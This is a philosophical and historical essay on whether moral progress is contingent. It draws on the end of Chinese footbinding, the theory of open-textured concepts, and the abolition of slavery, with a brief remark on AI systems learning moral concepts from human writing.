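Western philosophers have worked on ethics for about 2,500 years, and Gwern asks why so much of the apparent progress came in the last five hundred. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a similar question in *The Honor Code* (2010) about duelling in Britain, the British slave trade and footbinding in China. People had known the arguments against each practice long before it ended. In a passage quoted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, Appiah denies that people were "bowled over by new moral arguments".

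Chinese parents bound the feet of young girls for around a thousand years, usually breaking bones in the process. A missionary founded the first society against the practice in 1874, the imperial court issued an edict against it in 1902, and a nationalist government banned it in 1911. Appiah argues that footbinding ended because it came to bring shame instead of honour. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing "makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". Kang also mentioned the suffering it caused, which was nothing new, but his main concern was China's reputation, as Krause (2011) notes in her review, *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*. Krause objects that concern for reputation isn't quite honour, which on Appiah's own account also involves self-respect and a code of conduct.

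A family that stopped binding its daughters' feet while others continued risked having daughters whom nobody would marry. In Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, Appiah describes how the reform societies dealt with this. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, a family could stop without ruining its daughters' chances of marriage, which may help to explain why the practice collapsed so fast. Big Think's *How to Change Society* gives figures from the political scientist Gerry Mackie for a group of families south of Beijing, in which 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet but none born after 1919 did.

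Rose Hadshar's *How moral progress happens* (2022) criticises Appiah for ignoring economics and for treating the official bans as the end of foot-binding. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue instead that binding kept girls sitting at textile work, and that parents gave it up when imported and factory-made yarn reduced the value of that work. Using surveys of about 5,000 women, they found that the odds of having bound feet were about 2.1 times as high for girls who did handwork for income. Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips analysed mostly the same data with more controls and found that girls who made goods for sale were only 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet. For Sichuan province, the two estimates were about 2.5 and 1.05. These differences cast doubt on the economic explanation, but the surveys don't support the campaign against foot-binding as the explanation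 either, since girls who knew about the government's prohibitions were as likely as others to have had their feet bound.

After a week of reading secondary sources, Hadshar tentatively concludes that the campaign against footbinding brought its end forward by years or perhaps decades in the cities, and that economic change made that end close to inevitable by the middle of the century. If so, Appiah is right that new arguments didn't end the practice, but its end was not very contingent either. The case is also only indirect evidence about the moral circle, because the girls already belonged to their families and communities. Reformers changed how people treated them without having to extend moral standing to a new kind of being.

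### Testing claims about what might have been

Nobody can rerun Chinese history without the missionaries, so anyone who calls a moral change contingent needs both indirect evidence and an account of what might have gone differently. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, for which he draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) notes that Brown emphasises the unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists. The difference matters because a moment can be a fluke even if almost anyone living through it would have made the same choices.

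The best evidence against contingency is independent recurrence. Flight evolved more than once in animals, which suggests that it didn't depend on one lucky mutation. For moral change, the outcome has to recur, not just the idea. The Mohists of ancient China argued for impartial concern for everyone and helped defend besieged cities, but their view did not take hold. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, argues that many people came to support women's rights, gay rights and animal rights at around the same time, so the contingency of such ideas is probably "on the order of decades". This is a reasonable objection to giving one activist or book too much credit, but it is less convincing about whole civilisations, because people who read each other's books are not independent cases. Recurrence is also evidence about how a practice began. Hadshar observes that slavery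 arose in most societies at a certain level of development, whereas many societies with economies like China's never bound feet. The start of footbinding therefore looks more contingent than its end.

An argument that people had known for centuries can't by itself explain why a practice ended in a particular decade, though it may have been necessary. Timing is most useful for identifying causes when the possible causes reached different places at different times. In Chinese cities, footbinding declined around the time of the ban, and the first societies against it apparently preceded large imports of yarn. In the countryside, it declined in the 1920s and 1930s, as home textile work lost its value. The campaign may therefore have mattered more in the cities and yarn more in the villages, but pamphlets and yarn travelled along the same roads and rivers, so it is hard to be sure. Even after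 finding the cause, historians still have to ask whether it would have arisen anyway.

Near misses seem to be the most direct evidence that history could have gone another way, but they are good evidence only if the other outcome would have lasted. The imperial government banned footbinding in 1898 and soon repealed the ban, but it issued a new edict four years later. Such a brief setback suggests that the pressure for reform was strong. The government had also considered a ban in 1664 but dropped the idea, and more than two centuries passed before it issued one. A ban in 1664 might still have changed very little, because when an emperor condemned footbinding in 1838, nobody enforced his wishes.

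Finally, the objection to Huemer's trend applies to any change that spread by imitation or force, because the societies that adopted it are not independent evidence. According to London Review of Books' *Cinderella's Sisters*, Chinese reformers turned against the customs that Westerners criticised most, which included opium and prostitution as well as footbinding. Hadshar thinks that without foreign contact footbinding would have lasted decades longer. Forethought uses Mormon polygamy to show how outward conformity can become real conviction. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Societies that adopted a reform they were free to refuse would be better evidence.

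If the outcome did depend on accident and order, an AI that learns moral concepts from human writing will learn concepts shaped by one of many possible histories, and another AI that met the same cases in a different order might give moral standing to different beings. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) warns that people who can design the values of such systems may also make the moral norms of their own time very hard to change.

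## The view that the old concept leaves new cases open

On the third view of the record, people who extend a concept to a new kind of being are sometimes deciding that it applies rather than discovering that it already did. A historian could therefore find out exactly why a society granted moral standing to a new kind of being and still not know whether the society's old concept already covered that being, because there may be no further fact to find.

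### Gold, cats and mothers

Friedrich Waismann, a Vienna Circle philosopher who later moved to Oxford, proposed this in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". His German term for the idea meant "porosity of concepts". The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022).

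*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. Waismann's first example was "cat". You can check that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and hearing it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, it would be unclear whether to call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Waismann thought most words for things we meet in experience have open texture, even words that seem exact, such as "gold". Chemists could identify gold by the lines in its spectrum, but he imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it while emitting a new sort of radiation.

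*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and the gold example is open to this objection. If physicists traced the radiation to an impurity, most people would go on calling the substance gold, so they would have lacked information rather than a rule for using the word.

The example of "mother", from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, avoids this problem. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the fetus, and she raised the child unless an adoptive mother or stepmother did. Reproductive technology made it possible for three different women to fill these roles. Everyone involved can know who did what and still ask which of them is the real mother. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to look for an answer. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears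 when something speakers took for granted stops being true, as also happened with the old definition of death when surgeons began to transplant hearts.

Open texture differs from vagueness. Waismann described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. "Tall" is already vague because people hesitate over men of medium height, but they can make it precise by setting a minimum. Shapiro and Roberts suggest 1.835 metres. Nobody in 1900 hesitated like this over "mother", and no one could have written a rule for egg donation without first imagining it. Similarly, a law that sets adulthood at eighteen makes "adult" more precise, but it is little help with a creature that reasons like an adult a week after it comes into existence.

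Once a case like this turns up, speakers can decide that the word applies, decide that it doesn't, use it both ways depending on their interests, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But if two women both want custody of a child, a judge can't settle the dispute by calling one the genetic mother and the other the gestational mother. The judge has to consider what the women agreed to and what would be good for the child. An open question about a word can therefore come with a moral question that new vocabulary doesn't answer.

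People can have reasons for how they decide a case that the old concept leaves open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who brought open texture into legal theory, used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Ogleznev asks whether it also excludes electric wheelchairs and hoverboards. A judge who thinks the rule exists to keep the park safe has a reason to admit wheelchairs. Waismann likewise thought that speakers could criticise their language, discuss its merits and redesign it. His favourite example was Einstein, who showed in 1905 that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's frame of reference. Einstein had excellent reasons for this, and he did not get them from studying how people used the word "simultaneous".

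Waismann also doubted that one can always say whether a word has changed its meaning. Shapiro and Roberts quote his view that the expression "same meaning" is itself too blurred to settle such questions. If he was right, historians may never settle whether a reformer applied an old moral concept correctly or replaced it with a new one, even when they agree about everything the reformer said and did.

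### Hardness and its tests

Waismann's cases were mostly imaginary. The philosopher Mark Wilson collected real ones, largely from physics and engineering, in *Wandering Significance* (2006). Brandom's *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (2007) explains Wilson's account with the concept of hardness, roughly resistance to penetration. Engineers can test a sample by pressing, squeezing, striking, scratching, cutting or rubbing it, and the results don't always agree. Squeezing works well for rubber and plastics, scratching for ceramics, and striking for metals.

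Wilson therefore thinks of hardness as a patchwork. Each patch is a range of materials with its own suitable tests, and the patches overlap at their edges. Suppose two samples have properties between those of a ceramic and those of a plastic. One resists scratching better and the other squeezing. An engineer who extends the tests used for ceramics will call the first sample harder, while one who extends the tests used for plastics will call the second harder. Both are continuing an established practice correctly, and there may be no further fact about which sample is really harder. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, describes Wilson's position as the claim that "hardness" refers to different physical attributes in different patches.

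People seem to recognise suffering, like hardness, by several different tests. We usually ask adults whether they are in pain, but with babies and animals we rely on behaviour and anatomy. These tests mostly agree about an adult with a broken leg. A chatbot that reports pain but has no nervous system passes one test and fails another, so whether we say it suffers depends on which test we extend to it. However, nobody thinks that a material has a true hardness behind all its kinds of resistance, while most people think that the chatbot either feels something or doesn't. If they are right, at least one of the tests gives the wrong answer, and there is already a fact about whether the chatbot suffers, even though we don't know it.

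Wilson's account fits better where people agree on what a being is like but disagree about what matters. Suppose everyone accepts that a machine has long-term plans and feels nothing when they fail. Some people will say that nobody can wrong it, because it cannot suffer. Others will say that wrecking someone's plans is wrong even when it causes no suffering, as when a thief empties the bank account of a man who never finds out and dies happy. Each side extends something we ordinarily treat as a reason not to harm people.

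Almost all of Wilson's detailed cases come from the mathematical sciences, and Brandom asks whether the findings apply elsewhere. They might hold only for concepts that engineers use in calculations. Or every concept might have patches, and we can see them in hardness only because specialists have written whole books about measuring it. Brandom also considers an intermediate possibility, that ordinary concepts develop patches when people apply them to unusual cases and demand more precision than before. Doctors and judges have arguably done this with "death" and "person", so the intermediate possibility would be enough to make Wilson's work relevant to moral history.

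Wilson also explains why people believe that their concepts always had fixed boundaries. As De Benedetto recounts it, speakers first extend a word because it is useful to do so, and only later work out what the word refers to in its new setting. They then often apply that account to the older uses too. In Brandom's summary, philosophers looking back discard what now seem to be missteps and imagine that a commitment guided everyone from the start.

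But hindsight can't be the whole reason votes for women seem to follow from "all men are created equal", because some people saw the connection in advance. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls declared in 1848 that "all men and women are created equal", 72 years before the US Constitution guaranteed women the vote.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) retells a story from a 1982 paper by Wilson about islanders called Druids. On their island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The Druids have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. In Jackman's version, an islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane high in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands, he concludes that some aves aren't alive, and that by "ave" he had always meant a flying thing.

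If Edwin had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have been just as sure that it was not an ave. When he saw it take off, he would have concluded that some things other than aves can fly, and that by "ave" he had always meant a bird. As in the example of the cases at 4 and 6, the result depends on order, but here it is the order in which Edwin gets different glimpses of a single new case. He doesn't feel that he is making a choice in either version. Someone who extends a moral concept and finds the answer obvious may be in the same position.

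Philosophers disagree about what "ave" meant before the plane arrived. Wilson suggested that it referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. On this account, what a Druid says is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. So "Some aves are tasty" is true, but "All aves lay eggs" is neither, since it is true of birds but not of everything that flies. If we treat the 64 rules that fit the agreed cases of moral standing in the same way, only the ten agreed kinds of being have a settled status.

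Jackman prefers to say that later usage can settle what a word meant all along. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a kind of zebra found in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking kind, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and belong to a single species. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi region before reaching deepest Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Only the Kenyan kind has striped feet. On this view, then, whether it was true to say in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet depends on the route explorers took afterwards.

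This sounds as if the future were changing the past. Jackman replies that later usage helps make up the practice the earlier speaker was part of, but does not cause earlier events. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin can think he has always understood "ave" the same way only if he has a standing belief about the word, and that this belief would have to include events that haven't happened yet. Jackman could answer that people routinely mean more than they know, as when someone relies on lawyers for the meaning of "contract" without knowing what the lawyers know.

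On Jackman's view, later usage helps determine what earlier speakers meant only if it settles on an interpretation that their own usage left available. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex, and our narrower use doesn't make them wrong. If a community splits and its two halves develop a word differently, neither half's usage settles what their common ancestors meant.

Even with these limits, the theory is awkward for moral words, because whoever wins a dispute about an open case may also get to say that the losers had misunderstood their own concept. Winning would settle only how the word is used. A society that stopped calling a despised minority "persons" would not make it acceptable to harm them, even if the usage lasted for generations.

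### Whether nature fixes the answer

The opposing view comes from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s on natural-kind terms, which are words such as "gold" and "water" for kinds that exist in nature whether or not anyone classifies them. They argued that such a word refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people normally apply it to. The nature of gold turned out to be having 79 protons in the nucleus. A miner in ancient Greece who took iron pyrites for gold was therefore wrong, although nobody alive then could have told him about protons. A chemist given Waismann's radioactive substance would count the protons to find out whether it was gold. On this view, the case was never open, because the reference of "gold" already determined the answer before anyone came across the substance.

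Putnam supported this with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call it "water". Putnam held that our word has never applied to XYZ, and theirs has never applied to H2O, even before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart.

Shapiro and Roberts ask how anyone can tell which words are supposed to name natural kinds, though they neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this view. How we classify things also depends on our purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, biologists group them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. People seem to use the word "mother" for many purposes, which may be why no laboratory test could settle whom it applies to.

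Richard Boyd argued in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) that moral words work much as scientific ones do. On his theory, a word refers to the property that regulates its use, so that what people say with the word tends to become more nearly true of that property over time. Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with the conditions that make them support each other. On this view, people can be badly mistaken about goodness and gradually learn more about it, as they did with gold.

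One could extend Boyd's theory to moral standing. Perhaps our talk of wronging others has always tracked sentience, just as talk of gold tracked the element with 79 protons. If so, anyone who denies standing to a sentient animal is making the same kind of error as the Greek miner, even if every human agrees with them.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in the early 1990s by moving Putnam's thought experiment into ethics. On their Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "wrong" much as we do, to guide their own conduct and criticise each other's. But Horgan and Timmons suppose that the property regulating our moral words fits a consequentialist theory, on which what matters is how well things turn out, while the property regulating the twins' words fits a theory of strict duties. They trace the difference to temperament, since the twins feel guilt more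 readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a twin says it is wrong. On Boyd's theory, their moral words refer to different properties, so both claims may be true and they do not contradict each other. Two chemists who find out that one has been talking about H2O and the other about XYZ have nothing left to argue about. But Horgan and Timmons think the visitor and the twin plainly still disagree about whether to kill someone. They conclude that moral words do not get their reference in the way "water" does.

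In 2013, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell replied that people can disagree even if they mean different things by a word, because they may be disagreeing about how to use it. In one of their examples, two sports fans who know everything about the racehorse Secretariat's races might still argue over whether he was an athlete. One uses the word only for humans, so each may be speaking truly in his own sense. Their disagreement is still real, because calling someone an athlete confers a kind of honour and they disagree about whether a horse should have it. Similarly, the visitor and the twin could mean different things by "wrong" and disagree about which meaning should guide what people do.

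If this is right, Horgan and Timmons have not refuted Boyd's account of what moral words refer to, but defending the account this way takes away much of its appeal. People on each planet may accurately describe the property their own moral words refer to, and still not know whose concept to live by. Like the judge in the case of the two mothers, they would need reasons beyond the meanings of their words to decide.

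### When an extension is a mistake

On Boyd's view, an extension of a moral concept can be wrong even if it fits every agreed case, everyone accepts it and it never causes practical trouble. Getting more people to label more cases would help only to the extent that their judgments track the right property.

On Waismann's view there are fewer ways to go wrong, but people can still be mistaken about the facts, for example by believing that fish feel nothing. They can contradict cases they regard as settled, as the New York court did when its definition of a legal person left out babies. They can also draw a line that defeats the category's purpose. But if two communities avoid all these errors and still treat an open case differently, neither is wrong about what the old concept covered.

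The history of a dispute only partly helps us choose between these views. Chemists came to agree about gold once they understood atoms, and Boyd would expect something similar in ethics. When people know all the facts and still disagree, as they do about fetuses, they seem more like people arguing about a word with open texture. But stubborn disagreement can also come from bias or self-interest. And agreement doesn't prove that anyone has discovered anything, since people can also agree on a convention, such as driving on the left.

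The two views are also compatible to some extent. Boyd accepted that natural kinds can have unclear boundaries. Biologists cannot always say whether two populations belong to one species, and the theory of evolution explains why they should expect such cases. Shapiro and Roberts point out that a word can be clear in ordinary situations and still have open texture elsewhere. A case is open only if it combines features in a way that earlier usage did not provide for. Enslaved people could speak, reason and suffer just as their owners could, so slavery did not involve an unfamiliar combination of features.

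## Enslaved people: would slavery have been condemned anyway?

Slave owners knew that the people they owned could suffer, and they used the pain of whipping to control them. They also gave enslaved people complicated orders and expected them to understand. Defenders of slavery therefore had to explain why people so much like themselves could be property. Others might eventually have rejected those explanations anyway, or they might have done so only because of an unusual series of events in the late eighteenth century.

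### How defenders justified owning people

In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow another person's reasoning but could not reason well enough to run their own lives, and so were better off with a master. He was answering critics, most of whose names are lost, who held that slavery was contrary to nature and rested on force. He conceded that some captives were not natural slaves and that natural slaves often have the bodies of free men, which left buyers with no reliable way to tell the two apart.

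Roman jurists justified slavery without claiming that slaves were inferior. They agreed that slavery was contrary to nature but noted that all nations practised it. They reasoned that a victor could have killed his captives, so he had spared their lives by enslaving them. Europeans later used this excuse for Africans whom they had bought rather than captured in war. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, says that by the middle of the eighteenth century people had come to regard this excuse as a convenient fiction.

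Christians and Muslims drew a different boundary, based on religion. Brown told Rob Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, that Christians in Western Europe tortured and massacred each other but did not enslave each other. Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims. Some rulers on the southern edge of the Sahara evaded this rule by deciding that certain Africans who called themselves Muslims were not true Muslims. Both faiths thus treated some people as exempt from enslavement, and believers argued about who those people were.

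The best-known argument of this kind took place at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, before a panel of Spanish theologians and officials. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory to defend the conquest of Native Americans. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had spent decades in the Americas, replied that they were fully rational and pointed to their cities, laws and arts. The panel reached no collective verdict. The Spanish crown had already banned the enslavement of Native Americans in 1542. Las Casas did not at first oppose slavery itself, and had once recommended importing African slaves to replace Native Americans, which he later regretted.

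In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Scott, an enslaved man who had lived on free soil, sued for his freedom in a case that reached the US Supreme Court. Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that the Declaration of Independence's words about equality "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he held that its signers had not meant to include Africans, and that their descendants could therefore not be American citizens. He relied on how he thought people had used the words in the past, rather than on their general meaning. He was also wrong about that past usage, because, as Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in dissent, free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified. The Fourteenth Amendment, which companies later used to claim rights of their own, overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship in 1868.

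Some people had condemned slavery outright long before any of these disputes. Around 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, asked his congregation what price could buy a human being made in God's image. His sermon doesn't seem to have led anyone to organise against slavery, and churches went on owning slaves. According to Brown, the Jesuits became the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked their fellow Quakers how they would like to be slaves themselves, and three Quaker meetings in turn declined to decide the matter.

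The first national campaign against the slave trade began about fourteen centuries after Gregory's sermon, so its timing cannot have depended much on the quality of the argument.

### How a feeling became a movement

*Moral Capital* (Brown, 2006) tried to explain the timing. Brown thinks people rarely try to end a practice just because they recognise it as wrong, though historians had often assumed they would in the case of slavery. He told Wiblin that on cold days he walks past homeless people lying on warm grates in New York, thinks that perhaps he should do something, and goes on to his office. He also eats a lot of meat, which he considers ethically indefensible. He sees doing nothing as normal, so he wants to explain why people ever organise against a wrong.

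The Quakers were the first community to turn against slavery consistently. They had owned slaves since they arrived in the Americas, but slavery fitted badly with their pacifism and their unease about wealth. They also had no priests who could silence a dissenter. In the mid-eighteenth century many worried that they were becoming like everyone else, and giving up slaves was a way to be distinctive again. By the 1770s a Quaker who insisted on keeping slaves could no longer be a member.

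Where Quakers lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population, so Quakers could question slavery without threatening the whole economy. Barbados had many Quakers too, but its economy depended on sugar, and antislavery dissent there made little progress. This comparison is good evidence that Quaker belief alone was not enough to produce an antislavery movement. Even in Pennsylvania, the reformers at first cared mainly about Quakers' own conduct. When they asked wealthy Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners praised their principles but declined to help.

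Then the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. Colonists who objected to British taxes had claimed the rights of Englishmen, but Englishmen had to obey Parliament, so the colonists appealed to natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia, took the opportunity to send out many pamphlets about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

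Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but both now described slavery as somebody's fault, whereas most people had thought of it as the way the world worked. If owning slaves showed bad character, people could earn moral credit by opposing slavery. This credit is the "moral capital" of Brown's title. The idea of natural rights had coexisted with slavery for centuries, so Brown doubts that it would eventually have produced a movement without this quarrel.

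The British could earn the credit with little sacrifice. Few of them had met a slaveholder, and in 1772 an English court had ruled in Somerset's case that owners could not ship their slaves out of the country. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, its most tireless organiser, hoped to make a name for himself. Brown believes that every abolitionist except perhaps Benezet had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, though he doesn't think this made them insincere.

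The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing later research in The New York Review of Books, reports an estimate that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the first petition in December 1787. By 1833 almost 1.5 million people had signed petitions for emancipation. One petition from 187,000 women was nearly half a mile long.

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay £20 million in compensation, all of it to the slave owners. Both laws followed changes in government that had little to do with slavery. Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806, and the government that replaced his happened to contain several opponents of the trade. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and weakened the planters' allies in the Commons.

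Wiblin suggested that this makes the result look less accidental, since campaigners who keep trying for fifty years will probably meet a favourable Parliament at some point. Brown agreed. He thinks the movement was unlikely to start, but that abolition became far more likely once people were contesting slavery in every generation.

### Sugar, profits and market habits

If slavery was already failing as a business, Parliament would probably have acted against it without Clarkson or the Quakers. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery had helped finance Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that the West Indian colonies went into permanent decline after American independence. In his account, their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they grew more sugar than the protected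 British market could absorb. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation.

Seymour Drescher attacked the claim about decline in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. He used statistics on overseas trade, which Williams himself had relied on, to show that the British West Indies' share of Britain's trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long fall only well after 1807. At the start of the century the British colonies grew over half the sugar that the North Atlantic nations consumed, and Jamaica alone exported five times as much coffee as Cuba and Rio de Janeiro combined. Planters in most of these colonies needed new captives because enslaved people there died faster than children were born, so Parliament's 1807 ban on the slave trade cut off the labour supply of a growing industry. Between 1807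 and 1834 the enslaved population of Britain's newer sugar colonies fell by a quarter.

Williams still has defenders. In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Barbara Solow cited David Beck Ryden's finding that in the years before 1807 London's warehouses were full of unsold sugar and planters were begging Parliament for subsidies. Davis replied that the crisis Ryden described began only in 1799, and that Ryden had often overlooked how the war with Napoleon affected exports. In 1806 and 1807 Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market for sugar and coffee than ever before. A short glut might help to explain why the ban passed in 1807 rather than in the 1790s, but not why so many people with no sugar to sell had been signing petitions for twenty years.

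A more general economic argument is that machines would eventually have made slaves useless. Brown objects that slavery always served purposes besides cheap field labour. Rulers used slaves as soldiers and officials, rich families used them as servants, and men used them for sex. He says the typical slave in human history was a girl or a child, not a strong man. He also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

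Thomas Haskell, writing in 1985, thought that capitalism mattered because of the habits people learned from it. He asked why most of us feel little guilt about strangers starving on another continent, even though we think it right to help them and could sell our cars to do it. His answer was that people feel responsible for a distant evil only if they have a familiar and fairly easy way to prevent it. Long-distance trade made such methods familiar. A merchant who signed contracts with people he would never meet had to keep his promises and think about the remote effects of what he did. Haskell wrote that the market expanded "the conventional limits of moral responsibility", a phrase Sinha quotes in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*.

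This would help to explain the gap Brown describes between disapproving of slavery and acting against it. It also fits the campaign's boycott of slave-grown sugar, which gave any household an easy way to act against slavery across an ocean. But market habits were not enough on their own. The Dutch took to capitalism as early and as thoroughly as the British did, yet Sinha notes that they produced no strong antislavery movement. The American South also had highly developed markets, including one in human beings. These cases don't refute Haskell, who called the market only a precondition for humanitarian feeling. But since so many slaveholding societies met that precondition, it cannot show that abolition was bound to follow.

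### The part played by enslaved people

Most of these explanations are about what free people thought and did. Sinha criticises Davis for treating enslaved people's resistance as separate from abolition rather than as one of its causes. In 1791 slaves revolted in French Saint-Domingue, then the wealthiest slave colony in the Americas, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. By the 1820s this revolution and the Latin American wars of independence had left Brazil, Cuba and the southern United States as the only large slave societies in the Americas. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt that began at Christmas 1831, and Parliament voted for emancipation less than two years later. During the American Civil War, so many slaves stopped work or fled to the Union army that W. E. B. Du Bois called it a general strike.

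Revolt could also strengthen slavery elsewhere. When Haiti's large-scale sugar planting ended, Cuban planters profited and imported more enslaved Africans, and frightened owners across the Americas tightened their control. And because enslaved people had always resisted, resistance alone cannot explain why slavery collapsed when it did. Roman slavery, for example, survived the revolt of the 70s BC, even though Spartacus' army defeated several Roman forces.

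The history of resistance is better evidence about the moral judgment. Brown is sure that if someone had polled the Africans held in the Americas, they would have said that slavery violated their rights, whether they traced those rights to nature, to God or to the king of Kongo. They could reach that judgment without Enlightenment ideas. However, people can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery. Brown tells of slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria who were themselves captured by other traders and shipped to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and immediately resumed trading slaves. They seem to have thought that enslaving princes was wrong but enslaving other people was acceptable.

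### Abolition without Britain

Brown told *Asterisk* that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. But at least four places had acted against slavery before Britain banned even the slave trade.

Vermont declared itself an independent republic in 1777 and banned adult slavery in its constitution, ten years before Clarkson and his colleagues founded their society. It had few slaves to free, and some owners ignored the ban. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1780 that freed nobody immediately, but children later born to enslaved mothers would become free at 28. One could object that Pennsylvania was not a country. Somerset's case left slavery in the colonies alone, though one could argue that it had already set a British example. Both places fit Brown's larger account, because they acted during the revolution that he thinks made antislavery politics possible, and Pennsylvania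 was the home of the Quaker campaign. But Brown grants that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the revolution.

France is harder to classify. In 1793 its commissioners in Saint-Domingue, short of soldiers and at war with Britain and Spain, offered freedom to the colony's slaves. The National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies in February 1794. British force was part of the reason, but only because Britain was the enemy, and British troops preserved slavery in the parts of Saint-Domingue they occupied. Napoleon reversed the policy in 1802, and France abolished slavery permanently only in 1848, when it had Britain's example to follow.

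Haiti is a counterexample. Its people defeated a British army and then a French one. The British navy helped at the end by blockading French-held ports, but by then Haitians had been fighting for their freedom for twelve years. They also spread abolition. In 1816 President Alexandre Pétion gave Simón Bolívar ships and weapons for his war against Spain, on condition that Bolívar free the slaves in the lands he liberated.

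Brown's claim is therefore false as he put it. He has stronger evidence for saying that antislavery became an international force after 1815, when Britain emerged as the strongest naval power. Over the next fifty years, as Davis recounts in The New York Review of Books, Britain spent about £12 million suppressing the slave trade. It patrolled the African coast, bribed and bullied other governments into treaties, and sent warships into Brazilian waters. Brazil closed its slave trade in 1850 after British ships attacked slavers in its harbours.

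Even so, the patrols achieved less than their cost suggests. The economic historian David Eltis estimated that traders still landed about 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and that without British pressure they would have shipped about 290,000 more. On these figures, Britain prevented roughly one crossing in nine. Davis thinks Eltis gives too little weight to the long-term effects, such as encouraging antislavery movements abroad. American abolition is also harder to credit to Britain, because the United States ended slavery through its own civil war, although American abolitionists had learned a good deal from British ones.

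### Brown's caution and MacAskill's use of him

Brown is more careful about what might have happened than some of the people who cite him. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one, and there is "no way to know" how things would have gone. His statements about the odds vary. He told Wiblin that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Asterisk* he said only that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and added that he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. His evidence supports the second, weaker claim better. He shows in detail how particular events produced the British movement, but that can't establish that no other events would have produced one.

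MacAskill used Brown's work to argue that moral progress can depend on accident. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill dwells on the eccentric Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Lincoln or the Haitian leader Toussaint Louverture. MacAskill had explained that he was interested in the parts of the story that are hard to explain, and he quoted Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". That is a reasonable way to choose a topic, but it is risky when judging how much the outcome depended on accident, because setting aside the steady pressures and studying only the surprising ones will make the outcome seem more surprising than it was.

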